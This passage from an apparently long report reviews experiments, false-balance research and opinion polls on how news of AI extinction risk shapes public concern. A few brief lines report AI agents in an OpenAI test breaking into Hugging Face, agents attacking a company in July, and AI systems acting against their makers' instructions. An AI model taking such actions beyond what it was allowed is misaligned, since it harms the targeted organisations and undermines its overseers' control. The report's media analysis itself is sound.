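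Surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether reading the news changed people's views about humans losing control of AI. One possible reason is that people rated different statements about control before and after reading, which could have hidden a real change. The same problem weakens the finding on safety testing. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is the most trustworthy of the three.

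### Newcomers and experts

The largest shifts in any of these studies came from people who knew little about the subject. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees at their Harvard event in March 2026 before and after a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation and audience questions. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the talk, and Kestin raised counterarguments, including that chatbots learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI did.

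Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by 6 points. The median exaggerates the change. The survey offered seven bands of probability instead of asking for exact numbers, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Most people (54) chose the same band both times.

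| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The pattern is plausible, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. But participants rated their prior familiarity only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much before. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people.

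Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If they were less impressed than those who stayed to the end, the results overstate the event's effect.

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar experiment on 111 AI experts, including graduate students. Each read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization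 of events".

Field interprets the lack of change in opinions as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, even a fairly large change could go undetected.

### Fear, hope and jobs

Journalists must also decide whether to end an article on the danger or on what people might do about it. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article covered only the dangers, a hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope.

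The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. But readers found it less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough that they could be due to chance. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article worked less by making people feel hopeful than by persuading them that regulation could be effective. Explaining what governments could do about a danger therefore probably doesn't reduce readers' support for government action.

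Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so the results may reflect some other difference between the articles. The explanations are less certain than the main results because Johanna randomly assigned the articles, not readers' feelings. People who already favored regulation may have been more willing to believe that it works.

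Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* whether campaigners should talk about extinction at all. The researchers, some of them from the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilize the public to demand rules for AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

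Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give everything a high score. Of the six themes, jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

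Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about existential risk are ineffective. Their method can't show that, because it only compares messages with each other. If people found all 18 messages compelling but those about extinction slightly less so, the extinction messages would still have ranked last. The ranking also depends on how well the researchers wrote each message. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme.

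The paper suggests that warnings of extinction might fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and take more interest in things they can relate to their own lives. These are reasonable explanations for the ranking, but the survey didn't test any of them. The results do fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. For an editor, this means that a story about jobs will probably seem more relevant to most readers than one about extinction, though the extinction story may be just as important and may still move them.

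### Who gives the warning

Coxon's critics and supporters argued about whether he was a credible messenger, but there is little experimental evidence on how much the messenger matters. The closest test is about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed Americans a positive or negative text attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group saw no text. The 2,142 participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

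| Text | Change when a scientist was the source | Change when a journalist was the source |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text had a large effect on readers, while its source had almost none. But the journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions were based on science. The experiment didn't test how readers would react to a warning from a company's chief executive, or from a former employee who still owns shares.

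The negative text, which covered only energy use and emissions, also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Reading about a present harm increased a much broader worry, which is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis.

Findings about trust in other scientists may not apply to AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that people view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they think AI research is having unintended consequences. People may therefore see an AI researcher who warns of danger as either unusually honest or partly responsible for that danger.

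*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which telling people that scientists agree increased support for AI. The messages were about using AI for good causes. A reporter couldn't honestly write an equivalent message about extinction, because researchers disagree about it.

### Mixing hope with doom

News stories often quote someone worried about AI alongside someone confident about it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a very short version of this pairing on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read that AI could "spell the end of humanity", some that it could solve many of the world's problems, some both statements, and some neither. All then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

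Average support was 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the hopeful statement, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the warning and the hopeful statement was statistically significant. Adding the hopeful statement may have canceled out the warning's effect, but that effect was too small for the experiment to show this. Each statement was also only one sentence long, so reading it was not much like reading a news story.

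The researchers also added pictures, such as the robot from the *Terminator* films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. But support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw menacing film robots with the warning, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful statement. A picture editor who illustrates a warning with a menacing robot may therefore slightly strengthen its effect.

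Neither of these statements was a fringe claim. To learn how fringe claims affect readers, a researcher could show one group an expert's warning, a second group the same warning with a false anecdote about a rogue machine, and a third group the warning, the anecdote and a correction. Comparing the groups would show whether the anecdote makes the warning more persuasive and whether the correction damages the expert's credibility. None of the experiments described here did this, although researchers have tested similar combinations in coverage of climate change and vaccines.

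### Does human-like language mislead readers?

Critics of AI coverage often object to sentences in which a program "thinks" or "decides". Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether such language changes readers' views. In their study, 718 people outside the Doomsday group read one of two versions of neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

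The wording made little or no difference. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, which included views on losing control of AI and on who is responsible when it does harm, and was inconclusive on the other. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, also found that human-like language in a news story did not affect how far 529 people thought chatbots have minds.

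A bolder message can have an effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who watched a video presenting chatbots as companions then credited them with more thought and emotion. Videos presenting chatbots as machines or tools did not change these beliefs. Together, these results suggest that, at least for a single article, reporters should worry less about individual verbs than about the overall impression they give, though inaccurate verbs are still worth avoiding.

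### What the designs can show

The studies of warnings about catastrophe differ in how well they can separate the effect of a message from everything else.

| Study | People | Compared with | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | People who read no headlines | Ratings of risks and benefits |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 | Their own earlier answers | Probability of extinction, concern |
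| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 | Their own earlier answers | Views of AI |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Their own earlier answers | Probability of extinction |
| Field | 111 | Readers of a neutral article | Agreement with nine statements |
| Johanna | 1,200 | A control group | Risk ratings, support for policies |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | No one, as messages competed | Most and least compelling message |
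| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 | People who read neither statement | Support for AI |

A control group that reads nothing doesn't remove demand effects, because only the participants who read headlines get hints about what the researchers want. Some of the rise in concern about existential risk in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could therefore come from participants giving the answer the headlines suggested. This is less of a problem for their main conclusion, because someone who has just read five headlines about extinction has no obvious reason to think the researchers want a particular answer about job losses.

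None of these studies measured whether the effects lasted. Participants answered questions minutes after reading, or at the end of an evening at Harvard. They also read more attentively than most people read the news. Hou and colleagues, for example, paid people $16.50 and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine comprehension questions right.

Repeated exposure could have a larger effect than a single reading, or people could get used to the warnings and ignore them. By February 2024, warnings of extinction had been in the news for most of a year, so the control groups had been exposed too, and Hoes and Gilardi could only measure the effect of five more headlines. If the earlier coverage had already distracted people from immediate harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and the experiment would not have detected it. All the studies in the table also finished before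 September 2026, when Coxon's warning reached a much larger audience.

Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months, and found only small increases in these intentions. Trippenbach and colleagues studied what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded which messages people chose, not what they did afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but their article doesn't report how many people signed.

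## False balance in other sciences, and whether the lesson carries over to AI

Bingaman and colleagues tested a minimal version of two-sided AI coverage, giving some readers one sentence of doom and one of hope. Researchers have tested two-sided reporting much more thoroughly on climate change and vaccines, and mostly found that it misleads people. Either side of the AI debate could cite that finding to argue that the other, whether skeptics or people predicting extinction, should get less coverage. Whether either side would be right depends on how closely the AI debate resembles the ones about climate change and vaccines.

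### Where the idea came from

Quoting both sides works well in politics, where reporters aren't supposed to favor one. In science, most reporters can't check a claim themselves before a deadline, so they quote someone who disputes it and let readers decide. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how this habit affected American coverage of global warming.

They searched four leading newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, *Los Angeles Times*, *New York Times* and *Washington Post*) for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned global warming. They found 3,543 articles and randomly sampled 636. They coded 340 of these for how each one treated the question of whether people were causing the warming.

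| Treatment of the human cause | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 53% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on the human cause | 35% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on doubts | 6% |
| Only the human cause | 6% |

Over the same period the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded with growing confidence that people were contributing to the warming. Boykoff and Boykoff therefore called the balanced articles biased, meaning that the articles distorted what scientists thought, not that the reporters had a political motive.

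In 1988 and 1989 most coverage stressed the human cause of climate change. Balanced articles became the norm from 1990, as a small group of skeptics became prominent. In 1998 someone leaked an industry plan to train sympathetic scientists in public relations and to measure success partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Reporters who automatically looked for an opposing quotation would have made that plan easier to carry out.

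The study has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it treats the science as settled for the whole period. Steve Jones, a geneticist who later reviewed the BBC's science coverage, wrote in 2011 that scientists had genuinely debated climate change two decades earlier. So some of the balanced articles from the early 1990s may have been fair when they appeared.

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles on what governments should do, and counted as biased the 78% that balanced urgent, mandatory action against cautious, voluntary action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that Boykoff and Boykoff had confused what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, since the physics showing that carbon dioxide warms the planet can't settle whether a tax is better than a voluntary scheme.

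Newspapers can correct false balance. According to Discover magazine, Max Boykoff later found that balanced reporting in the same papers had fallen so far by 2005 and 2006 that their coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

### What balanced articles do to readers

Experiments on vaccine coverage can show whether anyone was misled, which counting articles can't. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper suggesting that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Few scientists took the idea seriously, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. *Sticking with the truth* (2013), a history of the scare in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, cites a count in which 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles about it were "balanced". But those figures include articles that mentioned neither side's view,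 so the share that presented both sides must have been lower.

In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned 320 undergraduates to read one of four articles. Three presented claims about a link between vaccines and autism: one only claims for it, one only claims against it, and one both. The fourth was on an unrelated topic. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and believed that experts were also less certain. They were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children, though that decision was presumably years away for most of them.

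A similar experiment with 327 people helps explain why. *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) found that balanced coverage lowered readers' certainty at least partly by making them think that medical experts were divided. Readers treated the structure of the article as information about the experts. This is reasonable if reporters choose a structure that reflects expert opinion, but the balanced articles in this experiment did not reflect it.

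### Does it help to say where most experts stand?

The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which reporters describe a dispute and tell readers how much evidence and expert support each side has. Reporters have to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, but they don't have to decide who is right.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this remedy under conditions that favored it. He showed 393 people a statement about economics with the exact percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some people also saw a short comment from one economist on each side, with labels explaining how he had chosen the comments.

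| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

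People who read the comments thought the economists agreed less about the carbon tax and taxi fares, even though everyone had the full count. They were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two statements that divided the panel.

Koehler found a similar but modest effect in experiments with film reviews. The effect was larger when he had people rate each excerpt, which presumably made them pay attention to it. He didn't test a scientific subject, where people might defer more to the majority or be more easily unsettled by a dissenter.

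Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result on climate change. In their three experiments, reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. A later statement about the broader consensus removed the drop and sometimes left estimates higher than before. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022), Rapp compared the problem to getting doctors' advice about surgery. If 99 doctors said you needed an operation to save your life and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99, but you might not if you met only one from each side.

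Another experiment suggests how these seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. The average answer was 69% in a control group and 64% among people who had read a falsely balanced article. It was 86% among people who learned that the real figure was about 97% before reading the same article.

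The statement clearly helped far more than the article hurt. But these readers still guessed 11 points too low, and Cook and colleagues had no group that saw the 97% figure without the article, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall the article caused. Koehler made that kind of comparison and found that opposing quotations do some harm even when readers have the count. A reporter should include the count and think carefully about whom to quote.

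The weight of evidence is harder to convey on television. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. They found no evidence that seating five advocates of vaccination opposite one denier reduced deniers' influence more than seating three on each side. A short explanation of false balance before the debate did reduce it, at least among university students.

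### How the BBC changed its approach

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, asked Jones to assess its science coverage. The Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) praised the coverage overall but criticized "over-rigid" use of the impartiality rules for giving too much attention to marginal opinions on vaccines, genetically modified crops and climate change.

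One of Jones's examples was a *Newsnight* discussion of an official inquiry into leaked emails from climate scientists. The inquiry had rejected the main accusations against the scientists, yet a prominent climate change denier spoke first, last and for the longest time. According to Physics World, Jones wanted broadcasters to have scientists debate qualified critics instead of politicians or activists.

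Helen Boaden, then the BBC's director of news, disagreed that science needed special treatment. She told Jones that context determines which views belong in a story. When she reported on HIV in Africa, she mentioned that some local people blamed witchcraft, because that belief was part of what was happening. Her example doesn't conflict with Jones's rule, since a journalist can report that people hold a belief without presenting it as a rival explanation of the disease. Reporters can treat conspiracy theories about AI the same way.

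The BBC accepted Jones's recommendations and agreed to appoint a science editor. According to the BBC Trust's *Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality Review Actions* (2014), nearly 200 senior staff attended workshops, which taught that a view's prominence should depend on the scientific consensus, "if it can in fact be determined".

It is less clear that programs changed. The BBC's management admitted that the workshops' effect on output was difficult to assess. In March 2014 Jones said the corporation was still making the same mistakes, according to *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management' says prof* (Ponsford, 2014). Settling the matter would have required another count of programs, like the one Imperial College London did for the original review.

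### How AI differs from climate change

Coverage can be falsely balanced only when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Jones cited a 2008 survey in which 82% of earth scientists, and 97% of specialists in atmospheric physics, said human activity had played a significant part in global warming. AI experts disagree much more about the probability of extinction, and those with more experience don't converge in the same way. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, highly cited researchers were about as likely as the rest to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

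Koehler's results suggest that quoting opposing experts is fairly harmless when experts really are divided, which is a good reason not to apply the climate lesson automatically to every article about AI extinction risk. A reporter who quotes both a worried AI researcher and an unworried one is describing a real disagreement, unlike a reporter who pairs a vaccine researcher with Wakefield.

The support behind the opinions is different too. Climate scientists could point to measurements showing that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by about 40% since 1800. Warnings of extinction from AI rest on theory, laboratory studies and incidents far less severe than extinction. Jones noted that even on climate change, opinion polls don't define truth. A reporter who describes the weight of evidence on extinction from AI would mostly be describing expert opinion, and should tell readers so.

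Experts are far less divided on whether the danger deserves study. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, though their question covered safety research in general, not only research on extinction. Someone who sees a 2% chance of disaster can want such research as much as someone who sees a 20% chance. An article that presents experts as evenly split on whether the risk is worth studying would therefore be a fairly clear case of false balance.

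Reporters covering climate change could also use financial interest as a rough guide to motives, because much of the organized doubt came from companies that sold fossil fuels. That guide doesn't work for AI, because people with a financial stake in it disagree about the risk, with the head of Anthropic giving warnings and the head of Nvidia dismissing them.

### Three claims that need different treatment

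"Is AI dangerous?" is too vague a question for a reporter to balance because it combines several claims, and the evidence and the division of expert opinion differ from claim to claim.

| Claim | State of the evidence or opinion | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not intend | Well documented | State it as a fact and report disputes about its importance |
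| AI could cause human extinction | Most surveyed researchers don't rule it out, but some do | Report both groups, then say how likely they think it is |
| AI will probably cause human extinction by 2030 | A small minority, judging by older surveys | Identify it as a minority view and give the reasons for it |

Outside investigators documented a break-in at Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI test, which is enough to establish that AI can behave in unintended ways. Inviting a guest to deny that such things happen would be like inviting one to deny that carbon dioxide levels have risen. Experts can still disagree about how far the people who set up the test were to blame, or whether a more capable system would be harder to control, and those disagreements deserve coverage.

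The claim that extinction is possible is weaker than it sounds, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand agrees with it. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, so dissent is common enough to report. But many skeptics don't deny that extinction is possible. Andrew Ng, for instance, wrote that he couldn't see how AI posed a serious risk of it, which may only mean that he considers the risk very small. Reporters should ask skeptics whether they think extinction is impossible or just very unlikely. "Experts agree AI could wipe out humanity" would be a misleading headline even if every expert gave a probability above zero, because readers would take "could" to mean a substantial chance.

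"Probably by 2030" is a much stronger claim. None of the surveys described earlier asked about that date, but in 2022 only 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, with no deadline, at 50% or more. Presumably fewer would have put it that high for the next few years. Even Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within ten years is well below "probably".

Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave an estimate of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the view has at least one well-informed supporter, a reporter shouldn't treat it as a fringe claim. But the article should say that few shared it when researchers last counted, several years ago.

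The role of a skeptic such as Ng therefore depends on the story. He has no obvious role in a report that establishes what the agents did in July. In a story about whether extinction is possible, he could explain why some experts think the chance is negligible. In a story about extinction by 2030, the dissenter would be the person predicting it, because the mainstream view is that extinction is unlikely by then.

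What governments should do is another separate question, as Inkstain pointed out about climate change. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% may disagree about pausing AI development, because one thinks a pause would work and the other thinks it would let a less careful developer take the lead. Reporters can balance the two views as they would in any other policy dispute.

### One believer and one skeptic

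A television program might invite one guest who puts the chance of extinction at 80% and another who puts it at zero. Koehler suggests that people who see two opposing experts may imagine the whole profession divided into two camps of similar size. Viewers who averaged the two estimates would arrive at 40%, eight times the 5% median in the 2023 survey, so the program would have exaggerated the danger while appearing neutral.

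The same pair could also make viewers too relaxed. If the two argue about whether AI systems ever act against their instructions, viewers may conclude that a documented event is a matter of opinion. Rapp has observed that some people who hear two sides choose the more comforting one, reasoning that they needn't worry if someone says so. A viewer who did this with AI could dismiss even the 5% risk that the typical researcher accepts.

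Replacing the two with moderate guests would hide how much experts disagree. In one of Koehler's film experiments, some people read two typical reviews instead of the best and worst ones, and they perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the count of reviews did. Similarly, if two researchers put the risk at 3% and 8%, the audience would not learn from them that some of their colleagues say zero and others say 50%. No pair can represent a range that wide, so the presenter has to describe it, preferably before the guests start talking.

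The presenter should also ask both guests about the same outcome over the same period. Someone who expects a disaster this century and someone who expects none by 2030 may not disagree.

Reporters can make coverage worse by choosing a poor skeptic to quote. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, criticizes journalists who presented President Trump's September 2025 warnings about the painkiller and autism as equal to scientists' rebuttals. On AI, Trump is dismissing a warning instead of issuing one. If a reporter uses his "hoax" post to represent the skeptical side, readers may think that only politicians doubt the risk, even though several computer scientists could make a better case. Jones's rule about qualified opponents would protect those skeptics as much as the people giving the warnings.

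### When the minority is right

Correcting for false balance risks excluding minority views that turn out to be right. For years most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress, and news organizations failed to report the work of Australian scientists who blamed bacteria. The scientists were right and won a Nobel Prize. Jones thought they should have had a hearing, though he admitted this was easy to say in hindsight. Unlike someone who blames ulcers on demons, the Australians had evidence that other scientists could check.

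Journalists misled by one false alarm may also miss a real one. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes how a Finnish researcher endured months of ridicule for suggesting that a flu vaccine called Pandemrix was linked to narcolepsy in children. Other studies later confirmed the link. Some scientists said the Wakefield affair had made them slower to believe reports of side effects, and few British or American reporters covered the story.

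Minority views about AI lie at both ends of the range. A newsroom that quoted only researchers near the median would leave out both those who consider extinction impossible and those who consider it likely. It can give both groups modest space, as long as it says how many experts agree with them and what evidence they offer.

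## Polls and studies of who believes conspiracy theories about AI

The experiments on AI risk news measured people's beliefs a few minutes after they read it, while opinion polls measure beliefs after years of real coverage. But pollsters have no control group of people who went without the news for those years, so polls are better for measuring how worried people are than for finding out why.

### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

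In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) began asking Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov has kept the wording almost unchanged, so we can compare answers from different years.

| Date | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
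| Late 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern in April 2026 was almost the same as three years earlier. It had dropped to 36% in between, according to the website MarketingProfs, and most of the recovery came between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). In polls of about 1,100 people, a gap of less than five or six points could easily be due to chance. The nine-point rise from late 2024 to the poll YouGov (2026) finished on 2 April is therefore probably real, but the two-point rise since June 2025 may not be.

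The one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023, between the first two polls in the table. If coverage of it had a large and lasting effect, concern should have been higher in November than in April, but YouGov (2023) found it slightly lower. Concern could have risen briefly and fallen again between the two polls. The April poll also followed the open letter calling for a pause, so it didn't measure opinion before the warnings began.

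Another problem with that first poll was that, just before the question about extinction, YouGov asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from the media and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people within days. This time it asked about the pause later, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI couldn't possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The total was 46% again, so the earlier questions had probably not produced the result.

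AI ranked fifth of the nine causes on the list, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

YouGov used the second poll to test whether citing the warning changed people's opinions. Among people asked only whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 57% said yes. Support was 61% among people who first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and 60% among those who also read the critics' view. Only about 330 people answered each version, so these differences are too small to mean much.

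### What concerned people believe

Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may think it likely, or may think it very unlikely but terrible. So the 45% of Americans who are concerned don't necessarily all expect it to happen.

The answers also depend on how specific the question is. In the second 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 45% concerned about AI a few weeks later. Both gaps are small, but the broader questions should have drawn at least as much concern, since AI is a technology and any extinction it caused would be the end of humanity. According to YouGov, naming a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

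Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The headline is slightly inaccurate because "could" is weaker than the "likely" in the poll, and because someone who ranks the cost of living and health care above AI may still care about AI.

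Poll respondents may not have thought their answers about AI through. Android Central (2025) covered a Yahoo/YouGov poll as evidence that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. But 61% of respondents also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Both could be true, because an AI less intelligent than humans could still help someone start a war, but most respondents probably didn't have this in mind.

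### Why one poll found 73%

The highest recent figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, April 2026 | How concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
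| Jain, May–June 2026 | How likely humanity was to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The first two polls worded their questions differently, so a journalist who reported that fear of extinction had risen from 45% to 73% in six months could mislead readers. "Could potentially threaten" describes a much weaker possibility than "will cause the end". YouGov also recorded 18% as "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding these people raises YouGov's figure to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which removes roughly a quarter of the gap. The wording probably accounts for much of the rest, though some of it could be a real increase.

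When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A story that cited only the 73% as evidence that Americans fear rogue AI would leave out this result.

Comparing different pollsters can also make concern appear to fall. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC after the September warnings. Coxon's warning probably didn't reassure people, so the difference more likely comes from how the two organizations find and question respondents.

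In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives about the same figure for protecting American workers. The first result does not necessarily mean that people fear AI will escape, since people can want the government to keep aircraft safe without expecting a crash.

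In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. He found that people often choose a middle answer if they can. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The negative group varied in size but was larger than the positive group in all five surveys. Reporters can rely on that finding more than on any single percentage, though it concerns AI in general and not extinction.

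### Did concern rise in September 2026?

Some headlines announced a sudden change. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a *Politico* poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. People can think this without being terrified, and only comparison with an earlier poll could show the change implied by "now". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also referred to fear. On the same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported more calmly that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

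Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation both happened between the two polls. However, people could become more afraid of a future superintelligence without expecting more harm from AI in their daily lives.

YouGov's results suggest that concern did rise, but mainly among liberals. According to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their minds, the national figure would rise by only about five points. The comparison covers three years, so it can't show how much of the increase came in September.

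YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump had called the danger a hoax days earlier, which may have widened the gap. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in Britain, where party loyalties are different.

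### Why timing can't show that coverage was the cause

Public opinion of AI had started to worsen before September, so coverage of the warnings may not fully explain any rise in concern that month. Semafor reported in July that nearly four in ten Americans in a Bentley University and Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved for the two years before that, and that the reversal was sharpest among young adults.

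Several other things were changing as well:

- **Jobs.** The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).
- **Use.** YouGov found that the share of Americans using AI tools grew from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in a later poll. By April 2026 it was about 65%.
- **Schools and the environment.** Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports for Pew that young adults are driving a rise in concern about both.
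- **Politics.** Data centers had become an issue in the midterm elections.
- **Real incidents.** AI agents had attacked a company in July. People who became more worried after hearing about it were reacting to an event, even if they learned of it from the news.

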